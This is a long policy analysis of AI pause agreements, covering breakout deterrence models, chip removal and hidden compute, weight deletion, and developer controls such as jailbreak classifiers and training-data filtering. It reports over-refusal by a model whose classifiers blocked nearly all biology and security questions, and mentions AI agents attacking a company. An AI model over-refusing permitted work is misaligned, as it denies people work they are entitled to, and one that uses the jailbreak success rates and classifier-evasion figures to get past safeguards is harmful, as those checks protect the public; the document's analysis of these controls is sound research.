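Gan suggests several ways to make an agreement last longer. Both countries could do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. The pause would then reduce the danger more, so each country would have less reason to cheat and would be willing to spend more on monitoring. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5. Negotiators could also tighten the detection deadline as the pause went on, or schedule an earlier restart.

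### The difference between deterring and preventing

Weak monitoring is enough to deter a breakout. The minimum rate is 0.032 findings per month, which catches only 32 per cent of breakouts within a 12-month window. This deters a government because, compared with complying, it would gain 0.7 if its breakout succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught. But if a government tried anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

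To let no more than 5 per cent of breakouts succeed, the countries would need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{w} = \frac{3.0}{12} \approx 0.25$$

findings per month at the start, or one every four months. That is about four and a half times as much monitoring as they would pay for. After two years it would take 0.52 findings per month. Even if the countries spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, they would catch 49 per cent of breakouts in time at the start and 27 per cent after two years.

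The countries could afford the stricter standard at the beginning only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of what the example assumes. Nobody knows whether that is realistic, since most of the technology for checking what chips do is still at the research stage.

Deterrence may be enough if governments ban a capability mainly because it could give one side an advantage. But if a single violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a violator's 68 per cent chance of success is far too high. Some governments will also misjudge the odds, or believe that their own scientists can avoid the risks.

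Iklé thought that a threat merely to restore the balance would not deter a cheat, even with a 90 per cent chance of detection. In Gan's model the only penalty is a return to racing, but a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The conclusions differ because Gan's governments all value the pause much more than a race. Deterring a government that thought the pause only slightly better than a race would take much more monitoring, and no amount would deter one that saw no difference.

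The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example, restarting is worth 1.0 to the country that discovers a violation and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. But the AI Futures Project's figures imply much greater danger than the example's 40 per cent. In Gan's simulations, based on those figures, racing from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent if both countries comply for 36 months. A country that found its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably destroy both. The rival would know this, so the prospect of detection would not deter it.

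Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, a race is safe enough that the threat to return to it becomes credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of full-speed development from 75 per cent to 25 per cent, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is worth so little to each country that neither will pay for adequate monitoring beyond the first few days. The threat is therefore useful only if a race would be dangerous enough to justify a costly agreement but safe enough that a government might really return to racing.

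### What removal changes

The window shrinks because the follower's compute grows, so stopping that growth would stop the shrinkage. Putting zero growth into Gan's equations, with his other figures unchanged, gives these results:

| When compute stops growing | Response window from then on |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | About 15 months |
| After one year | About 10.4 months |
| After two years | About 6.6 months |
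| Never | 12 months at the start, then falling |

A halt at the start gives a longer window than the original 12 months because the follower cannot add chips while catching up. The window then stays above the 6.9 months that the agreement requires, as long as the values and costs stay the same. A halt after two years comes slightly too late because the follower already has enough compute to catch up within the critical period. In this example, the last useful date for a halt is about month 22.

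Slowing the growth would also help. If the follower's research capacity doubled every two years instead of every year, the window would stay above 6.9 months for more than three years. Governments could slow or stop growth by limiting chip production.

Gan also compares ways of slowing the follower when only the leader pauses:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
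| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Own research 25 per cent slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |

Restrictions on chips would mostly affect the follower's own research and its growth, while better security at the leader's laboratories would reduce diffusion. Halving diffusion gains the most time, although the changes differ in size and the model does not include their costs. Security may matter even more than the table shows, because a follower that stole the leader's latest weights would close the gap at once, leaving no window. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a major government's hackers.

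Better training methods cut the hidden site's time from four years to 161 days, and removing chips would not stop those methods from improving. Gan's model leaves out such progress during a pause that both countries observe, but in practice some would continue. The AI Futures Project expects that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, their staff would find more efficient ways to run the models.

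Halting chip production and adopting Plan A therefore address different violations. Plan A's limits on algorithms slow a hidden project, which has few chips and can get more only by smuggling. A halt in production limits what a government could do if it took over its declared data centres, where most of the chips are. Governments would have to restrict both chips and research to keep breakout times from shrinking at both hidden and declared sites. *Additional research for Plan A* says a version that works mainly by limiting compute would be easier to enforce, but a hidden project would then benefit more from any advance in algorithms.

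Gan's model describes a hidden project less well if the chip register works. The follower's own research in the model is equivalent to only about 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. That is close to the largest share that Plan A estimates China could hide, so a hidden project of that size is conceivable. But the model also assumes that the follower's compute keeps doubling, and a working register would prevent that at a hidden site.

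### When the rivals are close

The main example assumes that the follower has much less compute than the leader and relies on diffusion. Gan finds that a stronger follower leaves much less time for detection. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries would not pay for this at the standard cost but would at half that cost, so whether near equals can begin an agreement could depend on making monitoring cheaper.

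If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The important question is then how large a lead must be to be decisive. The table gives leads in months of progress at full speed.

| Lead that would be decisive | Window at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | None | Never |
| 6 months | 6 months | Never |
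| 9 months | 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18 months | 22.8 |

In the AI Futures Project's illustration, the 18-month lead covers the whole period between AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The case for a pause between evenly matched countries therefore depends on how much damage a modest lead could do. We should expect the agreement to fail if a six-month lead would let one country disarm the other, but we can be more optimistic if only a finished superintelligence would be decisive.

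Equality in the countries' expected gains has a different effect. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, so the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Offering the follower 55 per cent moves the last workable month to 25.7, because the follower has the shorter window.

### How far to trust the dates

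All these dates come from one working paper, and Gan calls them conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He had no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project offered its figures for risk and speed as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both.

Doubling the time that development takes at full speed, from 18 to 36 months, only moves the end date from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The assumption about the leader matters more. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month advance is decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. The window gets shorter in every version that starts with one, so the general result does not depend on a particular set of values,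 though it does require compute to keep growing.

The model also simplifies monitoring. Every finding is true and public, so nobody has to deal with false alarms or argue about evidence, as governments did over Iraq and the Krasnoyarsk radar. The model includes the money and staff needed for monitoring, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Both omissions make agreement look easier than it is. The model also leaves out two possibilities that make agreement look harder when omitted. Governments might cooperate for longer because they expect to renew the agreement, and a pause might reduce investment in new chips.

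A larger doubt is what a breakout would achieve. Gan treats the follower as having won an advantage once it passes the paused leader, but in his simulation of a breakout at the start of a 36-month pause, the leader waits until the pause ends and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer learn from the leader after overtaking it. The follower's lead would be temporary, though it could matter if the follower used it to attack or extract concessions before the leader recovered. If only the final stage mattered, a follower in this position would gain little by cheating, and the agreement could survive with a much shorter response window.

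## What would removing chips, factories or model weights achieve?

Halting compute growth would keep the response window in Gan's model from shrinking, but it would leave every existing chip in place. Some proposals go further and would take away the chips, the factories that make them, the permission to train large models or the strongest models themselves. Four proposals show the range:

| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves | How others would check | Time it aims for |
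|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the supply chain | AI chips and the factories that make them | Ordinary electronics, existing models, expertise | Inspect closed factories, collect stray chips, keep track of specialists | No end date |
| Cap training | Large training runs and some research | Chips, under monitoring; existing models | Track chips, monitor their use, interview staff | Potentially decades |
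| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train models | Chip factories; chips that can only run approved models | Inspect factories, register old chips until their owners retire them | About 10 years |
| Delete the strongest models | Weights of a few leading models | Weaker models, a limited number of chips | No reliable check for hidden copies | Breakout time of 2 to 3 years |

Only the last row gives a breakout time, since the others give the length of the pause. A pause planned for ten years could still leave a violator only months from a dangerous model.

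### A supply chain with few suppliers

People take these ideas seriously because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC and ASML are the best-known bottlenecks. ASML builds only about 60 of its most advanced printing machines a year, and each costs $200 million to $400 million. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from a single German company, Zeiss. The high-purity quartz used in chipmaking comes from a few places, including Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

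PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* adds that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for an invasion of Taiwan. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development and regards these switches as part of a pause button that already exists. Without the switches, a ban on selling new machines would work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they own.

Most of the key companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says China can make the second-best type of printing machine but still needs other components from abroad. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300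 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American production.

Huawei's output is small by comparison, but even if each of the 62,000 were only as powerful as an H100, which is an underestimate, together they could repeat Grok 4's training run in under eight months. A halt that covered only American-aligned factories would therefore slow China but not stop it.

### Dismantling, capping and hardwiring

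Dismantling the supply chain is the most drastic option. Governments would buy out the companies involved, collect the AI chips and close the factories that make them. They would pay more than the market price for unrecorded chips that people handed in. The same factories make the best chips for phones and laptops, but supporters say consumers would lose little except AI, because those devices have improved so little in recent years. If some production lines stayed open, inspectors would have to check what those lines were making, which is harder than confirming that a whole factory is shut.

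The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposes limiting how people use chips rather than removing them. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted compute to train.

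The limits fit together well. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years, so a small company could build modest models without supervision but could hardly reach a forbidden one alone. The weak point is that groups could pool their chips. A hundred groups with 16 H100s each could reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if they could train together over the internet without losing speed. They would lose a lot of speed today, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

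The treaty depends on inspectors being able to tell what a chip is doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states might do if they did not trust this monitoring. As a last resort, they could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware had no power. This is easy to verify, but the pause would cost much more because nobody could use the chips for inference either.

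The hardwired pause is meant to avoid that drawback. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says he developed it with 25 other researchers. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making "inference-only" chips, and owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available.

Inference-only chips are plausible because training demands more of hardware than inference does. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training needs tens of thousands of chips working as one machine. A designer can leave out some of the operations that training needs and still have a chip that runs trained models efficiently.

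The most thorough version builds a model's weights into the circuits, so that the chip can run only that model. *AI baked into silicon* describes such chips from a company called Taalas. To make one for a different model, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers, which takes roughly two months. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by Chinese researchers, also proposes a design, though its purpose is to save energy. Such chips are not yet very attractive to buyers because better models soon appear. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to remove this drawback.

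A less thorough version would limit only the connections between chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. American officials have asked for comments on a rule that would limit traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Nobody sells chips with such limits built in, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no analysis of which limit would block frontier training while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. Better training methods would make such a limit less effective but would not affect a chip with its weights built in.

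The drawback of the hardwired pause is that the factories stay open. A factory making inference-only chips has the machines, materials and staff to make training-capable ones, much as Iran's sealed centrifuges stayed ready for use under the 2015 deal. Inspectors would therefore have to watch production throughout the pause.

### Deleting the strongest weights

A proposal from September 2026 would have governments delete the weights of the strongest models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Like the Iran deal, it sets its limits by breakout time, which here means the time needed to build AI that can help someone make a biological weapon or improve itself without human help. The target is two to three years.

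The limit would leave this much time because progress in AI is hard to predict. Governments could still respond if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but probably not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months. The limit would also change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the deletion of the next-strongest model to restore the lost time.

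Deleting model weights alone would probably miss the two-year target. The same proposal puts self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace and the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the leaders. A violator could start from those open-weight models, so deleting everything stronger would add at most six to eight months, for a total of roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Governments would also have to limit chips to be sure of reaching two years, and the proposal includes such limits. Allowing weaker models and more chips could give about the same breakout time as allowing stronger models and fewer chips.

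Verifying deletion is a bigger problem. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. A company could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove it had done so, just as Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed in 1991. A company that kept a copy would have an advantage over honest competitors. Deletion would be most useful for keeping the weights from outsiders who had not yet stolen them, and as part of an agreement that also limited the hardware needed to run a hidden copy.

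### How many hidden chips would be too many?

After a state has given up its chips, it can break the agreement with old chips that it has hidden or with new ones that it makes in secret. Breakout time is the shorter of the two routes:

$$B = \min(B_{\text{hidden}},\ B_{\text{rebuild}}).$$

Rebuilding a dismantled chip industry in secret would probably take many years, judging by China's difficulties in building one openly. Hidden chips are likely to be quicker. Krueger says that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough guess of a million unaccounted-for chips, discussed earlier, implies about 95 per cent. The difference is enormous:

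| Share of the world's frontier chips missed | Hidden chips | Time to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 20,000 | 2 years |
| 1 per cent | 200,000 | 10 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 1 million | 2 weeks |

These times are calculated as if every chip were an H100 and one violator held all the hidden chips, which is the worst case. Fithian argues for the more optimistic figure by pointing to paper trails. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. These records should work well for ordinary companies, but a government that wants to hide chips can keep its own purchases out of them.

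Fithian also says that GPT-6 Astra took perhaps four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. At that rate, 20,000 chips of the same kind would need at least 20 to 30 months. If the 99.9 per cent figure is right, a hidden project would need about two years to match today's most advanced models, and longer to surpass them.

Keeping that margin for ten years is harder. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The formula used earlier for efficiency gains gives some idea of how slow the gains would have to be. Suppose that 20,000 chips stay hidden and that governments want at least one year of breakout time left at the end of the tenth year:

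| Size of the dangerous run | Breakout time at the start | Fastest yearly gain that still leaves a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Grok 4's | 2 years | 1.07 times |
| 10 times larger | 20 years | 1.35 times |
| 100 times larger | 200 years | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 times larger | 2,000 years | 2.1 times |

The earlier estimates of past progress, 2.25 and 2.7 times a year, are higher than every figure in the last column. A pause would slow this progress, because researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a method works at scale. Hidden chips would also fail over the years, with no replacements. But nobody knows whether progress would slow enough. A ten-year pause should therefore include limits on research, or plans to keep reducing the number of hidden chips.

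### Does removal need less surveillance?

Supporters of dismantling expect dangerous AI to become cheaper to build, so if governments leave the chips in place, they will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and eventually a large part of the population. Alternatively, a disaster could surprise them, and they might bomb data centres in a panic. If governments removed the chips early, they would only have to monitor a few factories, their suppliers and the people who know how to run them.

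Removal avoids much of the conflict between checking and secrecy, because an inspector can confirm that a factory is closed without learning anything about anyone's training methods or customers.

Removal would still require some monitoring. New factories would be the easiest to monitor, since they need machines that few companies can make. Leftover chips would be harder, because governments would have to search private buildings for them, and each chip would become more valuable as the others disappeared. Smugglers already move large numbers of chips despite export controls, and higher prices would give them more reason to. If governments paid extra for undeclared chips, some owners would hand them in, but people who expected the payments might buy and hide chips beforehand to sell to the government.

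The specialists would need watching too. Knowledge of how to make the best chips is spread across TSMC's teams, so a violator would have to recruit many people. Supporters accept that governments might monitor former chip engineers to make sure they were not working on a secret factory, and say this would be nothing like mass surveillance. They are right that it would cover far fewer people, but it could last for an engineer's whole career. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants considered inspection unworkable, partly because it would require keeping track of scientists.

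The advantage also shrinks over time. *Is a pause enforceable?* puts the limit of enforcement at training runs that need about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the detection limit given earlier. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run that now needs 10,000 chips would need 16 after just under six years, and a violator could do it in an ordinary office.

Slowing those gains means watching researchers as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes checks on AI-assisted research, but because inference takes relatively few chips, these would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. They also could not detect work in a secret data centre. Dismantling most of the chips would make that coverage easier. The hardwired pause would not, because its inference-only chips could run an approved model that was good at AI research.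 Holliday, the philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, argues that such chips would prevent a model from training its own successor, but a model could still invent a better method for somebody with hidden chips to use.

### What removal would cost

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. A ban on the hardware would waste a large part of this investment.

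Large governments could afford to buy out the chips, though it would be expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, the world's 20 million or so frontier chips would cost $600 billion to $1 trillion, about as much as the four companies are spending this year. Fair compensation might be lower, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. But the figure leaves out the chip factories, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

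The loss of future income could be larger. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years, and the paper argues that investors who have bet on fast progress will not let the companies slow down.

Supporters of the hardwired pause reply that customers could keep using today's models, so most current income would continue. Krueger says the pause would not wreck the American economy. This is a good answer about current sales, but investors have also paid for the profits they expect from better models, and they would lose those even if every customer stayed. MIRI's team admits that its own treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

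Hardwiring a model into chips also has drawbacks. If someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its owner might have to replace chips instead of sending out a correction. At Taalas's pace, a new version would take about two months to make, plus installation time. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

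Medicine and science would lose some future models too. MIRI's treaty would still allow training below its limit, and existing models would stay available. For larger projects, Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. This would save much of the scientific value, but it would bring back the risk of a government seizing the chips. To ensure that a government that seized them would need at least a year to repeat Grok 4's training run, no country could have more than about 40,000 H100s within reach. Spreading the preserves among countries, as the 1946 planners wanted to do with nuclear plants, would help.

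### Unequal sacrifice and hidden stocks

The United States would give up its lead and far more hardware than China. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. But China might see a freeze as a way of keeping it behind permanently, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would lose important industries without having built the leading models. Compensation could help make up for the lost factories, but it would do less about the balance of power, because an American government that thought it was winning would want more than money to stop.

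Eichengreen and his co-authors answer that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a state that gained in the short term by cheating could lose more later if the agreement broke down. That argument is reasonable as long as no single violation is decisive. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control would have little reason to worry about later rounds.

Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will, though he says this could change quickly if AI did more damage. There is some sign of change in the United States, where according to Krueger 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026. But voters who oppose a data centre because of noise or power bills do not necessarily want to give up AI, and a ban on new buildings would leave existing chips running.

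Any negotiation would also give states time to hide some of their chips before they had to declare them, and Plan A's estimates of hidden Chinese compute assume that China would do this. Governments could reduce the problem by registering chip sales before negotiations start, which would do little harm to a company or state that didn't plan to cheat.

If dismantling kept factories closed for a generation, engineers would also lose some of their practical skill, as the American weapons laboratories did with Fogbank. The hardwired pause would keep engineers in practice, which would make the pause easier to end when everyone agreed to, but also easier for a violator to end early.

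### Restarting after a pause

Some critics fear that a pause would be too hard to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. MIRI's team agrees that its treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course is riskier. Closing the factories would make a mistaken pause especially damaging, because companies would need years to rebuild them after governments changed their minds.

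Other critics fear the opposite, that the "dry tinder" of chips added during a pause would let development restart too fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its compute grows. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total risk because the laboratory holds an imperfectly safe model for longer. But it subtracts 0.201 afterwards because the laboratory catches up faster and spends less time in the later stages. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk.

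The model assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If the danger rises faster than that, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit of the pause. Removing the chips would prevent such a rush. But the model also implies that if compute does not grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety only adds risk. For a laboratory that already has a risky AI model, removing hardware is therefore worthwhile mainly if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

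### Continuing development while preparing to slow it

Many people in the industry want to build the means to slow AI development without using them yet. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers decide together when to slow or temporarily pause. The company admitted that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The next month, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress examined their argument and recommends that national AI institutes work together on technical capacity for verification.

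The AI Futures Project proposes a sequence of measures for American companies, starting with a temporary ban on improving the best models. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The project sees the ban as a stopgap until rules are in place under which training may resume. The companies would keep their chips throughout.

This approach costs much less if the danger turns out to be distant or manageable, and governments would need its chip register and inspection methods for a removal agreement too. But it relies on somebody recognising the danger in time and on governments then acting quickly.

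Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects treaties of either kind. It points out that five countries had nuclear weapons at the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and four more have acquired them since, and it credits American power with most of the success in preventing others. Alliances and threats probably did matter a great deal. But four new nuclear states in more than half a century is fairly few, and we cannot tell how many there would have been without the treaty. American power would also help less with an AI agreement, because the United States would be one of the states that had to stop.

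Waiting also makes removal harder. MIRI's team expects hardware to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks to loosen. Even if neither happened, the number of hidden chips would grow with the total. A census that missed 0.1 per cent of today's chips would miss the equivalent of 20,000. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the same census two years later would miss the equivalent of 320,000, and the time the missed chips would need to repeat Grok 4's training run would fall from two years to about six weeks. Governments that waited would have to improve their detection methods faster than companies added chips.

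## Can a dangerous capability be removed from inside a model?

A developer can limit what its own models do without waiting for governments to count chips. Suppose a company worries that its next model will contain enough information about virology to help someone make a weapon. The company can monitor requests and block the dangerous ones, which is detection-based control, or try to build a model without that information, which is removal-based control. Deleting the model's weights would also remove the danger, but it would destroy everything useful in the model too.

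### Watching what people ask

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get past this training with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop an exchange that looks dangerous. The company writes rules about what to allow (college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals), generates example texts from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions:

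| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Requests and answers separately | Each answer together with its request |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Results against attacks | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

The figures in the last row measure different things, so they do not show how much the newer version improved. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the newer version without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, whereas outsiders had found one for the first version.

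Reading every answer together with its request would have required 50 per cent more computation. The newer system avoids most of that increase by first running a quick check on numbers the model already produces while processing text, then sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the system, reports a 40-fold reduction.

A classifier can interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it, so D and R together take only seconds. No other form of detection in AI or arms control is as fast. But the user can try again after a request is blocked, so companies also review each account's past conversations for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal, and can suspend users who seem to be planning harm.

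Suppose each attempt had the 4.4 per cent chance of success measured for the first classifiers, and attempts were independent. Someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

However, a company cannot close an account after every blocked request, because most of these requests may come from innocent people. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million requests are malicious and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.05 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 500, only 16 per cent of the blocked requests are malicious. Anthropic uses a milder deterrent. It charges users for some blocked requests in biology and two other categories, where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes.

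### What caution costs

The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Anthropic accepted far more mistakes when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release publicly. Anthropic therefore used a much larger "safety margin" than at any earlier launch, setting the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless.

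At first, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that the weaker model took over on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut these biology handovers by about 85 per cent. The classifiers still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Anthropic has since offered verified life scientists less restrictive access to some of its other models.

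For hacking, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
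| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The high-risk category is the hardest because a security firm and a criminal may send the same request. A classifier sees only the text, but whether the work is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. Hugging Face ran into this problem when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. It asked leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It then used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without those restrictions.

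### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove documents about a dangerous subject before training begins. The most detailed public test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the research nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

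Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. This step cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents and used almost no computing power. A small AI classifier then read the others and decided which to remove. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

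O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark published in 2024. WMDP covers knowledge related to biological weapons but leaves out the most dangerous details, so a good score does not mean that a model could help make a weapon. It was also later found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others.

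The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did better than chance on the multiple-choice version, but worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall noticeably.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, the equivalent of reconstitution in arms control. They trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, but they still contained much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much of this text.

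But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and anyone who could do that much further training could do more. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that good data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection that was actually dangerous would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such a collection would help.

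Anthropic ran a similar experiment. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the paper calls a 33 per cent reduction. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model did little better than guessing and the filtered one kept two-thirds of that advantage.

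Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's effectiveness is hard to predict. The classifier that best sorted artificial test documents made the results worse when they added it to the filter for real documents. A developer may therefore have to train a whole model to find out whether its filter works, which is expensive if the model is large.

Filtering seems to work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For the largest models, it reduced medical ability about as much as training with 1/7,000 of the compute would have. Medicine is a broad subject, so a narrower one might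 be harder to separate from related subjects.

### Knowledge that can be switched off

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from vaccine laboratories as well as terrorists. Developers could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but they would have to pay for another training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, GRAM, which stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate part of the model.

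GRAM adds a group of extra weights, called a module, to the model for each subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology module changes. After training, the developer can delete the module or keep it for trusted users. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, a single training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

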